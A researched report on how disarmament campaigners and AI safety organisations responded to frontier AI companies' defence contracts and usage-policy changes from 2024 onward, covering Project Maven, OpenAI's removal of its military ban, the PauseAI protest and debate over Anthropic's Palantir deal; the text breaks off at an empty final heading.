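# How disarmament groups and AI safety organisations reacted to frontier AI companies' defense work, 2024–2026

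## The two movements and their positions before 2024

In 2024 and 2025 four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, dropped or loosened their limits on military work or took contracts from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025). All four are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Disarmament groups, which here include the human rights organisations that campaign alongside them, seek legal limits on weapons. They objected to the defence work and asked governments for legal rules. AI safety organisations work mainly to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or permanent loss of human control through advanced AI. Some of them objected to the defence work and others defended it. How much the rest said can only be established by checking each organisation.

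### The disarmament groups

The main disarmament coalition is Stop Killer Robots. Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded it in New York on 19 October 2012, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Human Rights Watch (2013), the coalition's first coordinator, announced the campaign the following April. The founders feared weapons that would select and attack people without a human decision, and wanted a ban before any army had them. Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms division, wanted the world to reject such weapons "as repugnant to the public conscience".

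The Stop Killer Robots coalition had 139 member groups in 61 countries at the end of 2019, by its own count (*Defending multilateralism in 2019*, 2019), and it now has more than 300 in over 70 countries. Its steering committee includes Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Article 36 (a small British group that works on the law of weapons) and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics unrelated to the Red Cross.

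The disarmament groups want a treaty requiring meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand, judge and be answerable for each use of force. Speaking for the coalition at a UN meeting in April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) called this requirement and a ban "two sides of the same coin", since requiring human control over every attack would prohibit weapons that attack without it. The coalition's wording has since shifted from a comprehensive ban on "fully autonomous weapons" to a treaty that would prohibit some systems and regulate others.

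Only governments can make a treaty, so campaigners mostly lobby governments. Their main forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so a few states can hold up the rest. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an American international law journal, describes the deadlock just before 2024. A clear majority of states wanted binding rules, while the United States preferred voluntary good practice under the name "responsible AI". In February 2023 it published a non-binding declaration, which a Stop Killer Robots official called "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Campaigners had a precedent for seeking a treaty outside the CCW. When the CCW failed to deal with landmines and cluster munitions, willing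 governments negotiated treaties elsewhere.

### The AI safety organisations

AI safety organisations have no comparable coalition and no single demand. They worry about harm that very capable AI might cause or help people cause, whether or not an army owns it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, has worked for two decades on how to keep control of machines smarter than people. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. PauseAI holds protests and ControlAI lobbies legislators. Encode, which began as the student group Encode Justice, works on American AI legislation. 80,000 Hours gives career advice and points readers to jobs on AI risk, including some at AI companies.

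The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, has the widest range of the seven. Its proposals for AI in general are in its *All Open Letters*. In March 2023 it called on every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. That October it and Encode Justice proposed three US policies under the heading of licensing. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

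AI safety organisations try to persuade AI companies and their staff, American and European lawmakers, and the public, while campaigners against autonomous weapons focus first on diplomats. Military contracts are close to the campaigners' central concern. AI safety organisations care about these contracts to the extent that they make a catastrophe more or less likely, and people in that movement disagree about which effect they have.

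### Weapons, decision support and language models

Much of the later dispute depends on which kind of system a speaker means. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human action after someone activates it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* describes such systems as applying force on the basis of "sensor processing rather than human input", and adds that some have existed for years in narrow settings. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles fits that description. FLI's 2018 definition was narrower. It excluded systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human, and remotely piloted drones, because people control them. Governments at the CCW had still not agreed on a definition by 2023.

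A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests actions or targets to people, who then decide. Stop Killer Robots (2025) cites Lavender and Habsora, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, as examples. Because a person makes the final choice, such software falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, even when that person does little more than approve a list. The coalition came to see this as a gap in its remit, and in 2025 it extended its mandate beyond autonomous weapons to cover targeting and decision-support software (Stop Killer Robots, *Annual Report 2025*, 2025).

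A general-purpose language model, the kind that runs ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is harder to classify. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text and for no single task, so the same model can draft a leave request, summarise intercepted messages or rank possible targets. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites an anonymous Google DeepMind researcher who said that current models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. The researcher was still worried, because nobody had trained or evaluated the models for military purposes and because today's contract terms would set a precedent for more capable systems. Whether a customer may use a model for targeting or only for office work depends largely on the contract and on the company's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do. The companies began to change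 both in 2024.

### Project Maven

The first big fight over a technology company's military AI was about decision support. On 26 April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, signed the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, which created a team to field software "to augment or automate" the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Analysts had millions of hours of footage and could not keep up. The software was meant to detect and classify objects and raise alerts. The Department of Defense said that year that the software would start with 38 classes of object.

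Google won part of the work in September 2017 through a contractor, ECS Federal. Gizmodo and The Intercept (2018) made the contract public the following March. Google's executives played it down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept reported that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Google wrote to the coalition's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, that the work was "for non-offensive purposes" and that the software only flagged images for human review.

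Staff rejected this and signed an internal petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy against building "warfare technology" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). More than 4,000 signed, and about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to a source cited in *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project* (Alba). She did not rule out other military AI contracts.

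Six days later Google published its AI principles, which listed four applications it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to do so; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights. In the same text, Google said it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

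The weapons clause was narrower than the staff's demand. It is unclear whether it would have kept Google out of Maven, because injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model or, by Google's account, of software that labels objects in video. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out at the time that Pichai did not say how anyone would hold the company to the list. But in October 2018 Google declined to bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, reportedly because the work might conflict with the principles. It removed the list in February 2025.

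Disarmament groups were in this dispute from the start, though Maven was not an autonomous weapon. On 12 March 2018 Wareham wrote to the heads of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, recommending that they commit never to help develop fully autonomous weapons and that they support a ban. Stop Killer Robots' May post, *Google, other companies must endorse ban*, explained the concern that software that identifies objects could soon identify targets, leaving a machine to determine whom to attack. Academics made the same argument in ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, which had 1,179 signatures by late June. They wrote that once commanders trust the software, "it will be tempting to attenuate or even remove human review". They asked Google to leave Maven, renounce military technology and back a ban on autonomous weapons.

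Google staff sent the new principles to Wareham and thanked her for her input, but the timing suggests that the employees, who could resign, influenced the company far more than the campaigners did. The campaigners reached the same conclusion. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Rise of the tech workers*, Google workers became allies during 2018, and Google engineer Amr Gaber spoke in a personal capacity at the coalition's briefing for CCW delegates that August.

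In 2019 the coalition took the approach to other companies. It ran a pilot project in Silicon Valley. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation and co-founder of the campaign, asked major firms for their policies on autonomous weapons, and the headline in Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* gives the result. Over a weekend in October campaigners took a robot to the offices of Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Palantir with the message "Don't build fully autonomous weapons". Stop Killer Robots' *Inaction by states allows tech companies and a handful of governments* (2019), the press release for the visits, also quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who had resigned from the AI company Clarifai that year over its contribution to Maven. Google's withdrawal, in other words, had not ended the project. Other contractors carried it on. (The coalition later dated its letter to Google to 2019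 as well, but the post of May 2018 already discusses it.)

These approaches had modest results. Softbank, which then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it would not develop killer robots. Amazon's Jeff Bezos, who had called autonomous weapons "genuinely scary" and suggested a treaty, never answered the coalition's letter.

### The 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI safety organisation, campaigned on autonomous weapons long before the companies changed their policies. On 28 July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, it released an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", using the disarmament campaigners' own phrase. The signers' reasons were more strategic than the campaigners'. They argued that autonomous weapons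 need no rare materials, so once a major power builds them they will become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and will reach terrorists and dictators. They also feared a public backlash that would curtail AI's future benefits.

The 2015 open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons has 20,171 signatures in a copy kept by Stop Killer Robots (2015), 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The total later passed 34,000. Signers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also lists the centre's co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price as signers. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter the day it came out. In 2017, Musk and 115 other company founders sent a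 similar warning, which Human Rights Watch backed in *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017).

FLI had previously asked governments for a ban. In July 2018, weeks after Google's retreat from Maven, it asked its own field to sign a pledge. According to *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018), signers promised not to help anyone develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and called on governments to create strong international norms, regulations and laws. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the announcement. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Hassabis and Musk signed as individuals, as did Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had also signed the ICRAC letter on Maven.

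Two of the companies at issue after 2024 have leaders who made this promise, since Hassabis still runs Google DeepMind and Musk founded xAI in 2023. The promise covered only weapons that kill without a person involved in the decision, not decision support, so Google DeepMind could sign it while Google still had eight months of Maven work to finish.

The shared history also involves FLI and individual researchers more than the AI safety movement as a whole. CAIS, PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode did not exist in 2018, so their later responses to military AI cannot be a retreat from an earlier position.

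### How the reactions are compared

The comparison uses the same twelve organisations for every event, so that a contrast between a loud campaigner and a quiet researcher is not mistaken for a difference between movements. The disarmament groups are Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, ICRAC and Article 36. The AI safety organisations are FLI, CAIS, MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI, Encode and 80,000 Hours. Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people interested in AI safety debate, count as the views of the individuals who wrote them. Where a search turns up nothing, the finding is "no statement found". The organisation may have spoken in an interview, on social media or in private, and even if it said nothing, that is weak evidence of indifference. A missing statement means more for FLI, which has a record on autonomous weapons, than for 80,000 Hours,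 a career-advice charity that seldom comments on the news. The other four disarmament groups sit on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, so similar statements from all five are not five independent judgements.

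## January to February 2024: OpenAI removes its ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI explicitly banned military use of its models. That day it published a rewritten usage policy without the ban and did not announce the removal. The public found out two days later from Sam Biddle's article in The Intercept, *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

### The old and new wording

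The Intercept quoted both versions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* printed screenshots of them.

| | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "weapons development" forbidden | "develop or use weapons" forbidden |
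| Military use | "military and warfare" forbidden | No mention |

The new rule on weapons is slightly wider than the old one because it covers using them as well as developing them. OpenAI also told users not to injure people, destroy property or break into anyone's systems. But it dropped the blanket ban on warfare, under which a soldier broke the rules by using ChatGPT for any part of it. Under the new text, OpenAI treats an army like any other customer, and the test is whether a particular use harms someone.

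Much military work passes that test. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, gave the examples of helping analysts interpret data and writing software. The Intercept added processing procurement orders, and found custom chatbots on OpenAI's site that suggested American military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supports US combat operations, had speculated openly about giving ChatGPT to its analysts, a use that comes close to a decision-support system.

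The Intercept accepted that none of OpenAI's products at the time could plausibly kill anyone directly. It also could not tell how much the old ban had restrained anyone, because OpenAI would not say the year before whether it would enforce the ban.

### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted a few universal principles that people could easily remember, now that ordinary users were building their own chatbots. Felix said the military, like everyone else, could not use the models for weapons, injury or destruction, but declined to say whether the harm rule covered all military use. Clarity is still the only reason given in the changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), where the entry for 10 January 2024 describes an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific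 guidance".

After the story broke, OpenAI gave a second explanation, telling Common Dreams that some national security uses fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to encourage new tools for securing the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The company said it was unclear whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed such work. Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, spoke about the change at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January. According to NBC San Diego, she said the old text was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and many people thought it ruled out uses that OpenAI's supporters would welcome. The company was also talking to the Pentagon about preventing suicide among veterans.

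OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" because they stood in the way of conversations it wanted to have with the Pentagon. If it had only wanted a tidier page, it could have kept them, since they were among the clearest words on it. But OpenAI's DARPA work had begun while the ban was still in place, so the ban had not stopped it from working with the military itself. A month later, AI safety people argued mainly about whether the ban had ever been meant to prevent such work.

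### Three critics

The Intercept asked outside experts to read the two versions of OpenAI's policy. Each raised a different objection, and none was speaking as part of a campaign.

Heidy Khlaaf, engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use. Khlaaf's first objection was that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. The old policy banned warfare outright, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law, and much weapons development and warfare is lawful. This reading is fair, but OpenAI kept harm as a second test, with weapons as an example, so the gap in the new policy is lawful military work that OpenAI would not count as using a weapon.

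Khlaaf also argued that the models were not good enough. Language models are biased and often inaccurate, and they "hallucinate", producing false statements in fluent prose. Khlaaf expected military use to bring "imprecise and biased operations" and more civilian casualties. That risk depends on how closely a model's work is tied to an attack. An invented detail in a procurement form wastes money, but in an intelligence summary it could contribute to an attack on the wrong house. Some Pentagon leaders also had doubts. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had said in November 2023 that most available AI was not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

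Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, objected to the timing. Myers West said that militaries were using AI to target civilians in Gaza, which made it "a notable moment" to delete the words, but did not allege that OpenAI's models were involved in the targeting.

Myers West also complained that the new language was vague and left open how OpenAI would enforce it. There is good evidence that this problem was industry-wide. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 AI developers that spring and found that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce it. OpenAI's list was among the longest, with 46 kinds of prohibited use. Only seven of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited weapons content, so OpenAI's remaining weapons rule was stricter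 on paper than most of its competitors', but outsiders could not check how OpenAI applied it.

The third critic, Lucy Suchman, is a professor emerita of the anthropology of science and technology at Lancaster University and a member of ICRAC. Suchman focused on the change in wording from "military and warfare" to "weapons", which left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as its product was not a weapon in the narrow sense. Suchman thought it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to warfighting platforms and claim to have nothing to do with weapons, because a weapon is one part of a larger system that includes command and control (the software and communications commanders use to direct their forces).

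ICRAC's academics had made much the same case against Project Maven in 2018. Of the three critics' arguments, Suchman's also fits best with OpenAI's response, since Felix took a firm position on weapons but didn't address related military uses.

Suchman and Myers West both noted that military customers could also get OpenAI's tools through Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools. Klyman found that developers' contracts with such partners often restrict use, but could not establish how far those contracts alter the published policy. An army could therefore be using OpenAI's models through Microsoft on terms that no outsider had seen.

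### The protest at OpenAI's office

On Monday 12 February, dozens of protesters gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees were leaving work, VentureBeat reported. Holly Elmore, who led PauseAI's American branch, organised the protest with Sam Kirchner of a smaller group called No AGI. PauseAI US did most of the organising, according to a later statement that an EA Forum user posted alongside WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. PauseAI US has not worked with Kirchner's next group, Stop AI.

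The two groups disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. Kirchner thought nobody should build it, while Elmore wanted a worldwide pause on frontier development until it was safe. Both groups thought OpenAI should end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* noted that both also wanted outside regulation of AI development.

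PauseAI (2024) argued in its announcement that nobody could trust OpenAI if its "ethical and safety boundaries" could change "out of convenience". It said that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use without telling anyone, and that a week later TIME reported the company would take the Pentagon as a client. Most of the remaining text was about human extinction, including scientists' warnings and the 33,000 signatures on the 2023 letter that called for a pause.

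Elmore told VentureBeat that the same thing had happened with OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had bragged in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but in November it turned out that the board could not. Elmore asked what the point of such policies was if they never restricted the company, and concluded that AI companies could not govern themselves.

PauseAI, an AI safety organisation, openly opposed military work within five weeks of the change, but its reasons partly differed from those of the critics in The Intercept. Khlaaf and Suchman worried about what armies would do with the models. PauseAI mainly objected that a company racing towards AGI had dropped a safeguard, and it could have made the same argument about almost any other safeguard.

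*Holly Elmore's Shortform* explains that the protest had been in preparation for about six weeks as a general protest against OpenAI. The policy change then gave the organisers a "small ask", a concrete demand that gives journalists a reason to cover the event, alongside the permanent "big ask" of pausing AI. Elmore also cared about the demand itself, calling military work "a really important boundary" and writing afterwards that she did not want AI weapons.

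### The dispute among safety advocates

The criticism that followed came from people who shared PauseAI's fears. A day after the protest one of the participants, Mikhail Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, accused the organisers of misleading the public. ("EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded and staffed AI safety work.)

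Samin's first criticism was that the announcement said OpenAI was taking on the Pentagon as a client but left out what the work was: cybersecurity with DARPA, and talks about veterans' suicides. Three participants told Samin the next day that this surprised them. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they believed OpenAI was helping with military uses of AI, which might help Israel.

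A commenter named Jason agreed that an ordinary reader would have got the wrong idea, but took no position on whether anyone meant to deceive. His reply had the most votes in an archived copy of the thread. Elmore mostly accepted that readers had been given the wrong impression, but denied any intent to deceive. Elmore had not expected people to assume that the work involved combat or weapons, and regretted the misunderstanding.

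The first press release also wrongly accused OpenAI of changing its charter, the statement of its mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. Elmore had already corrected this error. It also appears in The Inside View's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, which has a section headed "A Change In OpenAI's Charter".

Samin's second charge matters more for judging the policy change. A usage policy binds customers, not the company, which could always have signed a separate agreement with the Pentagon, even for weapons. On this view, OpenAI had not moved any ethical boundary of its own. Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, similarly argued that asking a website's users not to send too many requests is not a promise never to make exceptions.

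This accurately describes how these documents work. Klyman too describes them as rules that bind users. OpenAI now spells out the arrangement in the version of its policy in force since 20 November 2026. The policy still forbids developing, procuring or using weapons, but OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to some restrictions, case by case and on written terms.

But Samin went too far in adding that the rewrite was mostly for readability. By then Makanju had said publicly that the old ban discouraged work OpenAI wanted to do. A rule that binds only customers can also serve as a public promise, because outsiders judge the company by it. Elmore's complaint that OpenAI had gone back on something was loosely worded but had some basis.

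Habryka also objected to the protest's aim. He had joined an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one, partly because he did not see why engaging with the military would much increase existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). He thought reversing OpenAI's change would not reduce that risk. He also disliked the thought that his presence at a protest about pausing AI would count as support for a demand about military contracts. This is one person's opinion, but it is the clearest explanation anyone gave during the episode of why someone who fears an AI catastrophe might not campaign against military use.

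Elmore replied in the comments on Samin's post that harmless work with the military is "a foot in the door to something more", so people should object before the weapons work starts. One reader of the LessWrong copy thought protesters could make this argument, but should then admit that they were objecting to a first step and not to harm already under way.

Elmore was right about the direction of OpenAI's military work. The company was working with the weapons maker Anduril by the end of 2024, took a Pentagon contract in 2025 and agreed to classified work in 2026. Futurism's *Against the Machine* mentioned the February 2024 protest in its 2026 account of the backlash. These developments don't address Habryka's doubt that military contracts of any size have much bearing on extinction.

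Elmore also gave a harsher explanation for the lack of support, writing in the Shortform post that effective altruists had a "courage problem" and were afraid of going against AI companies and losing their standing with them. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI agreed that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think themselves immune. Elmore's accusation was about opposition to AI companies in general, and the people who criticised the protest gave other reasons.

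### The other organisations

PauseAI is the only one of the twelve organisations known to have issued its own statement on the policy change. The closest any of the others came was a comment by ICRAC's Suchman, who spoke as an individual expert. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which is not one of the twelve, posted Biddle's article on its website the day it was published.

It is still unclear what the remaining ten did. Reporters who covered the change and the protest quoted nobody from Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Article 36 or the other six AI safety organisations. This is only weak evidence that the ten were silent, because reporters choose whom to call. The earliest LessWrong discussion found is the copy of Samin's post from mid-February, though an earlier thread may exist. The only group known to have held a street protest over OpenAI's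 decision was an AI safety group, so January 2024 cannot count as a case in which disarmament groups spoke up and AI safety organisations did not.

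## November to December 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and the argument among safety researchers

Between 4 November and 4 December 2024, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they would supply American defence or intelligence customers. Anthropic's deal was the most awkward for people concerned about AI safety. Former OpenAI researchers had founded the company in 2021 and promised to put safety first, and many people who feared an AI catastrophe had encouraged engineers to work there. When Anthropic's model, Claude, went onto a classified network, people concerned about AI safety had to decide whether military work was one of the dangers they were worried about.

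### Three deals in a month

Meta moved first. The terms for its Llama models had forbidden military use, but on 4 November it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes this as a break with the years after Project Maven, when many developers, including Meta, barred military applications. The practical effect is hard to judge because Llama models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where Meta cannot see how they are used.

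Three days later Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data for analysis, and its customers include armies, spy agencies and police forces. The partnership would let American intelligence and defence agencies use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform, on a system that the Defense Department had accredited at Impact Level 6. That level covers information classified up to "secret", one step below "top secret". Claude had been available on the platform since the start of the month.

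Few companies have that accreditation. Contractors need it to provide software for high-security government work, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024), so Palantir and Amazon gave Anthropic a way to do that work.

The partners expected officials to use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review and prepare documents, and make better-informed decisions in "time-sensitive situations", and said officials would keep their authority to decide. By that description, Claude would be a decision-support system when used for military decisions.

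Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with Palantir's platform and Claude, to automate much of its underwriting, cutting a two-week process to three hours. He promised the same advantage to the US government "and its allies". But an insurer can correct a wrong price later, which is not always possible with mistakes in defense work. Khlaaf's January warning about inaccurate models applied to Claude as well, and faster analysis leaves people less time to notice a detail the model has invented.

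Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, the deal made Claude the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. Palantir had already announced in August that it would provide Microsoft's language models to military and intelligence users, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir Adds an AI Company to Its Arsenal*.

Palantir had also taken over the work on Project Maven after Google withdrew, and in May 2024 it won a $480 million Army contract for the Maven Smart System, a prototype for identifying enemies and targets with AI. The November announcement did not connect Claude with Maven, but Futurism cited the contract as a sign that Anthropic was in "ethically murky company", and asked whether the company was simply after money as it prepared to raise funds at a rumoured valuation of $40 billion.

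OpenAI's deal came closest to combat. On 4 December it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones, missiles and the software that controls them, to improve American defences against drones. OpenAI's models would help operators detect, assess and respond to airborne threats, and the companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about these threats.

OpenAI's usage policy still prohibited customers from developing or using weapons. The company considered the partnership consistent with its policies because it did not involve building systems designed to harm others. That reasoning holds if a weapon is something that hurts people, but it is doubtful if a weapon is anything that destroys a target by force. The definitions used by campaigners and AI safety organisations allowed the same disagreement, since Human Rights Watch's definition of an autonomous weapon covers purely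 defensive systems and FLI's does not.

The Washington Post reported that week that some OpenAI employees had objected on an internal forum. They asked for more information and doubted that the company could confine the technology to defence. One pointed out that Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, had also started out in air defence. Managers answered that the work was limited to defensive systems, and other employees supported it. No protest on the scale of the 2018 petition at Google is known to have followed.

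### What Anthropic had allowed since June

Claude was added to Palantir's platform under terms that Anthropic had published five months earlier. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, applied to everyone who used its products. But in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, also published that June, Anthropic explained that it had written contractual exceptions for a few government agencies it had chosen.

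Anthropic allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. All its other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic's support page on the exceptions also listed domestic surveillance as still banned.

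Anthropic would fit the restrictions to each agency's mission and legal powers, and would consider how willing the agency was to keep talking to the company. The exceptions did not apply to any model it judged to "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" or to show even low-level autonomy.

Anthropic relaxed its rules on one kind of work for selected customers but kept its ban on weapons, the restriction that matters most to Stop Killer Robots. The November deal did not change the wording of these rules. The coalition's later claim that Anthropic "withdrew" its restrictions is therefore too strong.

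The coalition still had a reason to be suspicious. Analysts who watch for signs of an attack serve commanders as well as diplomats, and they can use the same skills to locate a person an army wants to kill. Anthropic's published terms did not settle whether an analyst who uses Claude to find that person is "using" a weapon. Suchman's objection to OpenAI's new policy in January, that a weapon is one part of a larger system, applies equally to Anthropic's exceptions.

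Anthropic may never have had a general ban on military use to withdraw. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* includes it among the developers that had one, but according to a 2025 EA Forum essay that was otherwise fiercely critical of the company, Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had never committed to refusing military work. The June wording supports the essay, since the bans Anthropic listed concern particular uses and none excludes military customers as such.

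### Hubinger's defence

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose duties include finding where the company may be making safety mistakes. After the Palantir announcement, he replied on LessWrong, in *evhub's Shortform*, to someone who asked whether he supported the deal. He first disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had run the text by the company before posting it, but said the views were his own. He also said that Anthropic had been very open with its staff about the partnership and that the news had not surprised him.

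Hubinger wrote that anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously should see the US government as an extremely important actor. He did not explain why in the post, but the usual reasons are that a government can regulate AI companies, help protect them from foreign spies and negotiate with rival states. He then argued that trying to block the government from using AI was "not a viable strategy". If the government is going to use AI whatever safety people do, they gain little by refusing to deal with it.

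Hubinger accepted that there were lines a company should think about very carefully before crossing, but he did not name them. He thought using Claude for intelligence analysis was "definitely fine".

Hubinger ended by warning against an "everything-bagel" version of AI safety, in which preventing catastrophe would not be enough and a company would also have to rule out every way a government could misuse its models. He borrowed the phrase from the journalist Ezra Klein, who had criticised "everything-bagel liberalism", the habit of loading so many worthy aims onto a public project that it fails.

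The premises about the government support talking to it, advising it and testing models with it. They support selling to it only if the sale gives Anthropic something those other contacts would not, and Hubinger did not say what that was. One commenter suggested that Anthropic would gain experience of running its models in high-security environments. That experience could matter a good deal because Anthropic expects one day to guard a model that thieves could use to cause a disaster.

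The bagel argument is stronger, and was the best reason anyone gave that autumn for an AI safety organisation to leave campaigning on military contracts to others. A small movement that campaigns on every misuse of AI may lose the allies and attention it needs to campaign on the worst ones. But Hubinger was defending a company's conduct, and a company has duties that a campaign group lacks. Someone can agree that extinction matters most and still hold Anthropic responsible for what its customers do with Claude.

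### Would military work make AI more dangerous?

People who largely shared evhub's fears disagreed in their replies to him. One commenter, who claimed to be a frequent critic of Anthropic, mostly agreed with him. The commenter was a little worried that work with the Defense Department would harm Anthropic's judgement and make it harder for the government and the public to hold the company to account, but did not think military technology or intelligence analysis were a significant source of risk from AI. Habryka had expressed a similar doubt about the February protest outside OpenAI.

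Another commenter guessed that military work makes catastrophe somewhat more likely. The commenter saw about a 15% chance that roughly today's methods are enough to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In that case, the future would go well mainly because training shapes what powerful models do, and training them to kill or to treat people as adversaries would leave more room for things to go wrong. The commenter added that nobody has a good theory of alignment, so people should be wary of dismissing the obvious guess that models trained to kill people will cause more problems of that kind.

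By the same reasoning, military training makes little difference in the other 85% of cases, where training cannot keep a powerful model safe anyway. That leaves a small added risk, as the commenter claimed. The argument also has little to do with the Palantir deal as announced, because the agencies were getting existing models for analysis. It applies better to OpenAI and Anduril, which planned to train models on data about drone threats, and best to any future model built for combat.

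Another commenter mostly agreed with the common critic but made an exception for some kinds of autonomous weapon, which could make it easier to lose control of AI or to stage a coup, since a leader with an army of machines does not need soldiers to obey. The commenter also counted stronger American security as a benefit, and so found the net effect unclear, and thought Anthropic's deal was a long way from such weapons. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's usage policy was too strict about weapons, while Stop Killer Robots had the opposite complaint.

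One reply argued from human rights rather than extinction, warning that anyone involved in the project might end up with the blood of millions on their hands. Its writer expected the deal to wear down moral inhibitions in San Francisco until companies there shipped the best surveillance tools to dictators. The writer cited human rights reporting on Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar and on Saudi executions over social media posts that the authorities had traced with Western software. They allowed that extinction might matter more than genocide, but doubted that people who had helped with such work would stay motivated to prevent extinction. Another participant had little objection to the US military as a customer and worried more about ties to Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded Palantir.

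### Terms that outsiders cannot check

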